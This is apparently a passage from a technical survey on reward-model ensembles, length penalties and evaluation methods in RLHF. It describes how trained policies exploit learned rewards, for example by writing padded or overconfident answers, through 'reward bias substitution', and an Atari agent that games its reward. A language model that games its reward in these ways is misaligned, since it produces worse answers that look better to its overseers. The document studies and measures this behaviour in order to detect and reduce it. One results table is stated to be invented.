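A fix that works on its target can still do harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four seeds per setting. They then tested the policies on general-knowledge questions, some multiple-choice (MMLU) and some free-form (TriviaQA). For the free-form questions, the policy also gave a probability that its answer was correct.

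| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At the highest penalty, free-form accuracy was 15 points lower (95% interval for accuracy at that setting, 29% to 52%), and the policy was slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Without a penalty, free-form accuracy stayed at its level from before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop. Agreement with the user showed no clear change.

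Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty encourages short, confident answers, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confidence. They did not directly test whether the policy gained reward through confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from falling accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty did harm than that the policy switched to exploiting confidence. It also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

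### Why fixed test responses can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test responses can distinguish a successful fix from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. The proof describes each response with three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds all three, and the fix removes length from the sum. The three numbers are independent of one another on the test responses.

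The effect on a trained policy depends on how these features are correlated in the starting policy's responses. The covariance rule given earlier is exact here if the features are normally distributed. When each has a variance of 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by λ. The table shows the change from the policy trained before this fix to the one trained after it, for four starting policies at λ = 1.

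| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | The bias has moved |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, longer responses tend to be better, so removing the reward for length lowers quality. In the paper's version of the two middle rows, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, so confidence falls. The paper's definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a reduction, as a sign that the bias has moved, which seems too broad. The table reverses the sign of the correlation. The proof still holds, and the example fits the length-penalty experiment better, since hedging makes answers longer and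 less confident.

The reward model, the fix and the test responses are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Adding more pairs or measuring more features would not make the scores differ between rows while the responses stay fixed. The same is true when a developer replaces a single reward model with an ensemble, because the test scores still don't depend on which policy comes next.

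A partial exception is when the test responses come from the starting policy, because a developer can then weight each one by e^(r/λ) to estimate what training will do. This works only if the sample contains the kind of response that the trained policy will write. In the earlier summary example with λ = 0.02, only about one in a billion of the starting policy's summaries was as long as the trained policy's average, so no realistic sample would include one.

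### Testing on the policy's own responses

The trained policy's responses provide the missing information, which is how much true quality and each spurious feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these changes are enough to distinguish the four outcomes, though this follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, the developer must estimate true quality and can only detect changes in features that someone measures. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and using at least two unrelated starting policies. None of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that its method succeeded by this standard.

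Best-of-n is the way to run such a test that takes the least compute. Lamparth and colleagues used it to re-examine two published length corrections on five reward models, with 64 candidates per prompt. A correction by Huang and colleagues fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across all responses to a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, the within-prompt average rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction by Fein and colleagues instead removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal representation. On the general instructions, it weakened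 the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models and improved the selected responses for four.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, but the choice of λ can distort the comparison. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, halving all the scores has the same effect on training as doubling λ and leaves ranking accuracy unchanged. Averaging shrinks the spread of scores, so it weakens optimisation in the same way. In the earlier normal model with quality and error variances of 1, a single model's scores have a variance of 2, and the average of five members with rho = 0.1 has a variance of 1.28. At the same λ, the ensemble's policy then reaches a 36% lower KL. Some of the apparent reduction in reward hacking would therefore come from weaker optimisation.

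Comparing policies at the same KL is fairer, and it can reverse the result for a bias that all members share. If every member has the same length bonus, averaging reduces the other errors but not the bonus, which becomes a larger part of the score. In this example, the ensemble's policy would lengthen its summaries by 25% more than the single model's policy at the same KL.

Developers should count features in the untrained policy's responses and again at several points during training. Eisenstein and colleagues used such counts in their experiments to find that lists had become more common. A count alone can't show that a change is bad, since people may want some of the extra length. It also misses anything the developer did not think to count, so someone should read a sample of responses from before and after training.

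### When the evaluator shares the members' errors

Most studies use another model's judgement in place of true quality. If that evaluator learned the same length bonus as the ensemble from the same comparisons, it scores padding as an improvement, and the difference between its score and the ensemble's does not reveal the shared bias.

An evaluator with independent errors causes the opposite problem. If it overrates a response, every member seems to underrate that response by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that such noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the members, while the disagreement among them stays the same. Let c again be the members' shared error and η the evaluator's error. The shared variance that a tester measures is

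Var(c − η) = Var(c) + Var(η) − 2Cov(c, η)

This estimate is too high by Var(η) when the evaluator is independent, and zero when the evaluator makes exactly the same errors as the members. So a single imperfect evaluator can make an ensemble look worse or better than it is.

Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two evaluators.

1. Put the scores of the ensemble and both evaluators on a common scale.
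2. For each of m prompts, draw two responses and calculate the ensemble's lead for one over the other.
3. Subtract the first evaluator's lead from the ensemble's to get Δ1, and the second evaluator's lead to get Δ2.
4. Average Δ1 · Δ2 / 2 over the prompts.

The result estimates the variance of the ensemble's error. If the ensemble gives one summary a lead of 1.2 and the evaluators give it leads of 0.7 and 0.2, then Δ1 is 0.5, Δ2 is 1.0, and the pair contributes 0.25. Comparing two responses to one prompt removes any constant offset. The evaluators' noise cancels on average because independent errors are as likely to make the product too low as too high.

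In a simulation with four members, the true error variance was 0.625. As each evaluator's noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one evaluator rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two evaluators stayed at 0.62.

The correction works only if the evaluators' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's. If the ensemble shares its length bonus with just one evaluator, the bonus cancels in that evaluator's Δ but remains in the other's, so it adds nothing to the average product and the estimate misses it. Both evaluators must therefore be free of the bias being tested. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of evidence, such as a program that checks exact answers and a held-out model.

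A reliable estimate also requires a lot of data. On school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used exact answers and a reward model as the two evaluators. With 80 response pairs, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin needed to guarantee an upper limit was about 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require roughly 100,000 pairs. So far, only simulations have confirmed that the correction works.

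### Audits of real reward models

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab built ensembles from five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a Llama-based reward model as the evaluator. Two small language models generated up to 32 candidate responses for each of 200 test prompts. The table compares one DeBERTa model with a four-model ensemble that includes it and covers all three families. Overstatement is how much higher the ensemble scores the selected response than the evaluator does. Lost quality is how far the evaluator's score for that response falls below its score for the best candidate.

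| Model writing the candidates | Overstatement, one member | Overstatement, four members | Lost quality, one member | Lost quality, four members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

Overstatement fell by 33% and 46%, but lost quality fell by only 10% and 16%. So a lower score for the selected response is not good evidence that the response is much better. The audit tested only a few combinations of members, so it can't separate the effect of adding members from the effect of which members were used.

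A later audit addressed this by testing all 31 combinations of the five models on school mathematics problems. Averaging all five beat a typical single model. It also selected a correct answer 2.5 percentage points more often than the best single model, chosen on separate data (95% interval −0.8 to 6.7). The average selected a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, while perfect selection would have reached about 37%. None of the other combining rules, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, clearly beat the average.

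In a third experiment, Afrin and Shihab changed the evaluator. On mathematics problems, the rankings of a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the two models tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which model evaluated it. Length and formatting are also most likely to mislead on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key.

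### How independent is another model family?

Choosing an evaluator from another company's model family gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On preference pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions in the main test, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

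Better models may be even less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether claims were true. If two such classifiers accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

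p1 · p2 + ρ · √(p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2))

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy matters more than correlation. According to the formula, if each classifier accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving one classifier's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 6.3%. A developer choosing an evaluator should therefore prioritize accuracy over a different model family.

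Human judgements can correct some of the remaining error. In *Wrong Together* (2026), Zerhoudi used six language models from four families to predict how people in 12 countries would answer survey questions. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and this shared error could not be detected from their disagreement. Zerhoudi estimated the shared error for each question from human answers in seven countries, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Much of the shared error also cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries, because it affected both equally. Comparing two policies can cancel shared error in the same way, but an evaluator's length bonus cancels only if both policies write equally long responses. A developer can compare responses of similar length, or use a few hundred careful human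 judgements to estimate how much the evaluator overrates longer ones.

None of these studies measured reward models on the outputs of a policy trained against them. Because the correlations range from about 0.3 to 0.8 depending on the task, it is best to treat an evaluator from another family as a partial check, and to check at least some of the responses against known answers or with careful raters.

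### Choosing a fair baseline

An ensemble of five uses about five times as much computation as one of its members, so beating a single member doesn't show that the extra computation was well used. The fairest comparison is with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. The computation needed for fine-tuning and scoring grows roughly with the number of parameters, so five models of 2 billion parameters should be compared with one of about 10 billion. Five heads on one network need only one pass, so they are best compared with a single model of the same size. If the developer pretrained the members specially for the ensemble, the comparison should include that computation too.

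The best individual member is another useful baseline. Kohli notes that an earlier study favouring panels of judges compared them with the average judge, which panels usually beat. The panel of nine scored 72.0% on one dataset, where the best judge scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where the best judge scored 84.2%. This was not an equal-compute test because the judges differed in cost, and the best judge was identified on the same questions used for the comparison. A developer should choose the best member on separate data and spend as much effort tuning the baselines as the ensemble.

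### Reading a table of results

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer compares a 2-billion-parameter reward model, a 10-billion-parameter one, an ensemble of five small models with different fine-tuning seeds, and an ensemble of five small models built on different pretrained networks. The last three take about the same compute to fine-tune and run. The better summary is also the longer one in 65% of the held-out pairs. Before training, the policy's summaries average 30 words, and 10% of them copy a whole sentence from the post. All four trained policies have the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and careful raters compare 400 summaries from each with the starting policy's.

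| Test (invented results) | Single model | Larger single model | Finetune ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out accuracy | 70% | 73% | 71% | 72% |
| Accuracy when the better summary is longer | 82% | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Accuracy when the better summary is shorter | 48% | 54% | 49% | 64% |
| Padded version preferred to the original | 68% | 65% | 69% | 55% |
| Win rate, evaluator trained on the same comparisons | 80% | 85% | 84% | 81% |
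| Win rate, careful raters | 61% | 68% | 62% | 70% |
| Average length after training | 44 words | 43 words | 46 words | 34 words |
| Summaries that copy a whole sentence | 22% | 21% | 24% | 23% |

The finetune ensemble has higher held-out accuracy than the single model and scores better with the evaluator, but it shows no sign of relying less on length. It prefers padding as often as the single model does, its policy writes slightly longer summaries, and the raters see no clear improvement. The evaluator also ranks it above the diversified ensemble, while the raters rank it well below. This is consistent with the evaluator having learned the same length bonus.

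The results support the claim that the diversified ensemble relies less on length. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair shrinks from 34 points to 13, the preference for padding nearly disappears, and the policy adds 4 words instead of 14. The raters also prefer its summaries to the single model's by a margin that chance would not easily explain. But copying still doubles, so the results don't support a claim about spurious features in general. They also don't show that the ensemble is a better choice than the larger model. The ensemble leads by only 2 points, and with 400 comparisons per policy, the difference between two win rates is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

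Other results would suggest that the fix had failed. If copying had risen to 40% and the raters' win rate had fallen to 55%, with the length results unchanged, the bias would probably have moved from length to copying. If accuracy had dropped to 60% when the better summary was longer and risen to 85% when it was shorter, the ensemble would have overcorrected. A preference for the unpadded version wouldn't by itself show overcorrection, since empty words make a summary slightly worse.

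One training run per column would also be too few, because two policies can differ by chance however many summaries the raters read. In a pilot study on choosing training data, Afrin and Shihab trained three pairs of policies. All three differences favoured the same method (0.035, 0.033 and 0.002), but the 95% interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

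## New method or transferred technique

Nearly every technique described so far existed in some form before anyone used it on reward models. Whether a paper that uses one counts as new depends on what the paper changed or found. It may change the algorithm, meaning the loss or the combining rule. It may apply an existing algorithm in a new setting, with a different kind of model, data or use. Or it may measure or prove something previously unknown, which is possible even with an old algorithm.

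### Ensembles before reward models

Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, tuned neural networks by cross-validation and then reduced the remaining error further by combining several similar networks. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact account of when this helps. Let f be the true value for some input, v_j the prediction of network j, and V the average prediction. Then

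(V − f)² = average of (v_j − f)² − average of (v_j − V)²

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the variance of their predictions. Suppose the true value is 1. Two members that predict 2 and 4 have squared errors of 1 and 9, an average of 5. Their mean is 3 and their disagreement is 1, so the ensemble's squared error is 4. Two members that predict 0 and 4 have the same squared errors, but one prediction is too low and the other too high. Their disagreement is 4, so the ensemble's squared error is only 1.

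This equation already contains much of the later theory. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement plus the variance of the mean error equals a single member's error variance, which is the same identity averaged over responses. Krogh and Vedelsby also warned that a strongly biased ensemble shows little disagreement and gains almost nothing from averaging, and that low disagreement doesn't imply low error. They noted that a developer can measure disagreement on unlabelled data, and suggested increasing it by giving members different training examples or mixing different types of model.

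*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) reviewed ways to build ensembles, including resampling the training data, using different subsets of the input features and starting from different random weights. One reason Dietterich gave for using ensembles was that many models can fit limited data equally well, so averaging them lowers the risk of picking a bad one. D'Amour and colleagues later described a similar problem, which they called underspecification, but they were concerned with models that also perform equally well on held-out data and differ only on other kinds of data.

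Most reward-model ensembles follow the recipe from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained each network on all the data, with different random starting weights and shuffling order, and recommended five networks as a default. Resampling the data made their results worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, trains five members on all the data with different seeds, and cites the earlier paper as a reason not to train members on less data.

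### Reward predictors and penalties before language models

Averaging several reward models also predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They usually trained three reward predictors, each on comparisons drawn with replacement from the full set. They normalised each predictor's output and averaged the results. People compared the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, although in some tasks choosing clips this way worsened performance.

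Agents exploited the learned reward in these experiments too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. They reported changing only the timing of the comparisons, so the agent was presumably still training on the average of three predictors. They remedied the problem by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. They also tried a single predictor, but they compared the agents' overall performance and did not examine whether averaging reduced this kind of exploitation.

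Penalties for uncertainty have a similar history. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained agents from a fixed set of recorded experience. Their method learns a model of how the environment responds to each action, then trains a policy inside that model. They observed that a policy may exploit regions where the model is inaccurate, which is the same problem as reward hacking with a different learned model. Their solution replaces the reward for taking action a in situation s with

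r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ is the weight of the penalty, not the KL coefficient. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the policy's true return. In practice, they estimated u from the learned model's predicted variance.

The formula is easy to apply to reward models, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the members' disagreement can be far smaller than their error. In the earlier example, five members had learned bonuses of 0.018 to 0.022 per word. If readers are indifferent to length, the average error is 0.02 per word, while the standard deviation among the members is only 0.0014. The penalty would have to be about 14 standard deviations to cover the error, and the developer couldn't learn this from the members' scores.

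### What the authors say is new

Coste and colleagues acknowledge what they borrowed. They took inspiration from earlier evidence that "learning multiple estimators and combining them can help improve robustness". They cite optimisation textbooks for the mean and the minimum, and MOPO among others for the variance penalty. They claim "the first study of using ensembles to counter overoptimization" in fine-tuning language models with RLHF, which seems a fair claim about the setting.

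Coste and colleagues go further in their review of related work, writing that they know of no earlier use of ensembles to make RLHF more robust, especially for language models. This broader claim is harder to defend because Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three predictors in 2017. Coste and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as the one that popularised RLHF but do not mention its ensemble. They also leave open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did.

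Eisenstein and colleagues describe the study by Coste and colleagues as recent, concurrent work on a similar question. They say their own study differs in comparing pretrain and finetune ensembles, using human comparisons instead of labels from a model, and examining real reward hacks that ensembles failed to prevent. These differences concern the evidence and do not include a new way to train or combine reward models.

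Afrin and Shihab are the most explicit about what is not new in their work. They write that their contribution is narrower than introducing ensembles, the analysis of correlated errors or the selection of examples by disagreement. Of the formula for the variance of an average, they say, "The identity is exact but is not itself our novelty claim." They credit the effective-size formula to a 1965 textbook on survey sampling and note that Kohli had already applied it to panels of language models. They describe their own inconclusive pilot on choosing data by disagreement as another example of what Gleave and Irving had warned about.

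They do claim the results described earlier, which are the bounds on search, the proof about shared errors and the analysis of noisy evaluators. The bounds rely on standard results about the largest of several random errors, newly applied to the response that an ensemble picks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove new theorems about an existing method. They say that ensembling had worked in practice without formal guarantees, and they supply a rate of convergence for the resulting policy.

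### How much the setting changes

There is a strong case that seed ensembles and conservative aggregation are transferred techniques. Each member trains independently on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The mean, minimum and variance penalty can be applied to any numerical predictions, not just rewards. A programmer with an existing deep-ensemble library could run most of these experiments after changing only the data and the output layer.

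Reward models, unlike classifiers, lack a common scale. A developer can average classifiers' probabilities directly, but reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only differences between scores. Christiano and colleagues had already faced this problem and normalised each predictor. They generally compared clips that started from different situations, which linked scores across situations and left roughly one free constant per predictor. People compare language-model responses only with other responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant for every prompt. Normalising each model once doesn't remove those constants, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss, which is a small but real addition to the algorithm.

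The policy's search for errors in the reward model is a weaker argument for novelty. MOPO addressed a policy that searches for errors in a learned model three years before Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles against reward hacking in language models. The search does distinguish reward models from most image classifiers, whose inputs aren't ordinarily optimized to fool them.

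The better argument is that the same method has a different effect when the ensemble members start from a pretrained model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained whole networks from random weights, so a new seed could change everything a network learned. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, a new seed changes only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the data. A developer who follows the 2016 method exactly therefore gets much less diversity than its inventors did.

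Gleave and Irving suspected in 2022 that reward models built on the same pretrained model were too alike to make a good ensemble, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by repeating the pretraining. They also discuss an earlier experiment whose evidence was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues had trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the result. A gap between the two scores opened as the policy moved away from its starting point, but both reward models used base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds. This was a finding about reward models that could not have come from the older literature on ensembles trained from scratch.

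### Methods with more claim to a new algorithm

Training ensemble members to disagree is also an older idea. Negative correlation learning, which comes from evolutionary computation, rewards networks during training for differing from the ensemble's average. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that this technique exploits Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, and identifies a group of papers spread over a decade that also exploited it.

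DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled cases from a different distribution. They can therefore help even when the spurious feature correlates completely with the label, where members that fit the labels have almost no room to disagree on the labelled data. Negative correlation learning could not solve that problem, which is a good reason to call the newer losses new algorithms. However, they were developed mainly for image classification, and no published work has tested them on preference pairs.

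HyRe is partly a transferred technique and partly a new method. Dietterich's review describes Bayesian voting, which weights each model by how well it explains the training data. HyRe keeps this structure but uses a few labels from the target task and counts mistakes instead of using probabilities. Lee, Williams and colleagues credit earlier work for the update rule and for the fixed random functions that keep the heads different. They also acknowledge that multi-objective optimisation uses similar exponential weights during training. They present the combination as a new method for adapting a model after training.

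They support that claim by comparing HyRe with existing ways of weighting the same kind of ensemble. A majority vote, which needs no labels, reached 83.7% accuracy. With 40 labels, an existing method that finds the weights by convex optimisation reached 84.5% and HyRe reached 87.7%. HyRe needed only five labels to reach 85.7%. This comparison is stronger evidence for HyRe than its gains over an unadapted reward model, because the convex optimisation method also used labels.

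The product of experts needed less adaptation for reward models. Clark and colleagues had used it for classification in 2019, and a preference pair is a classification problem with two answers, so the formula applies almost unchanged. Shen, Zheng and colleagues transferred it with some adjustments to address a bias that matters particularly in RLHF.

The table applies the three-way test to each technique.

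| Technique | Older source | New algorithm? | New setting? | New finding about reward models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed ensembles | Deep ensembles | No | Yes for language models, though not for learned rewards in general | Pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds, and some hacks survive both |
| Conservative aggregation | Worst-case optimisation and MOPO's penalty | Only the term that aligns scores | Yes | It can help, but much less consistently with human labels |
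| Disagreement training | Negative correlation learning | Yes, for classifiers | Not yet tried on preference pairs | None so far |
| Head reweighting | Bayesian voting | A new combination of known parts | Yes | A few labels can improve on equal weights |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues' work on classifiers | Minor changes | Yes | Answers still grow longer in training, but by less |

The ensemble technique with the strongest claim to being a new algorithm is the only one without evidence from reward models. Describing ensembles against spurious features as a new method for RLHF therefore combines the novelty of that technique with the results of others.

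### What a claim to a new method would need

The adaptation of ACE to preference pairs sketched earlier would be a transferred technique, however well it worked, if it only replaced photographs with pairs of responses. To count as a new method, it would need a component that exists because the data are preferences or because a policy is being optimized for high scores. One candidate is a rule that leaves out nearly identical responses, which is needed because labels are noisy. Another is redrawing the unlabelled pairs as the policy changes.

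They would then have to show that this component matters, most naturally by comparing the full method with the transferred technique alone, using equal compute and tuning effort for both. The size of the gain should also fit their explanation for it. If the rule for near-identical pairs deals with label noise, for example, its advantage should grow when the experimenters add noise and shrink when they remove it. A gain that stays the same at every noise level would suggest some other cause, such as a better learning rate.

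The comparison should include both a single reward model and the closest older method, as HyRe's did. It should also use responses from a trained policy, several training runs, and an evaluator that wasn't trained on the ensemble members' data. None of the work discussed here on using ensembles to reduce reward models' reliance on spurious features meets all these conditions.

### Why a transfer can still be a contribution

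The deep-ensembles paper is a good precedent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues said that people already used ensembles of networks to improve accuracy. They claimed to be the first to study how useful ensembles were for estimating uncertainty and to compare them with the leading approximate Bayesian methods. Their simple procedure matched or beat more complicated ones, and that result was worth knowing even though ensembling was decades old.

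Transferring a technique is also informative because it can fail. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to approximate a square wave, repeatedly adding one new training example. The ensemble learned faster and more consistently when they picked the input the networks disagreed on most, out of 800 random ones, than when they picked examples at random. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips by a similar rule and found that it hurt in some tasks. Gleave and Irving found no improvement over random selection on comparisons of summaries. The selection rule was nearly the same each time, so a developer would have needed an experiment on language reward models to learn that it was not worth spending a labelling budget on.
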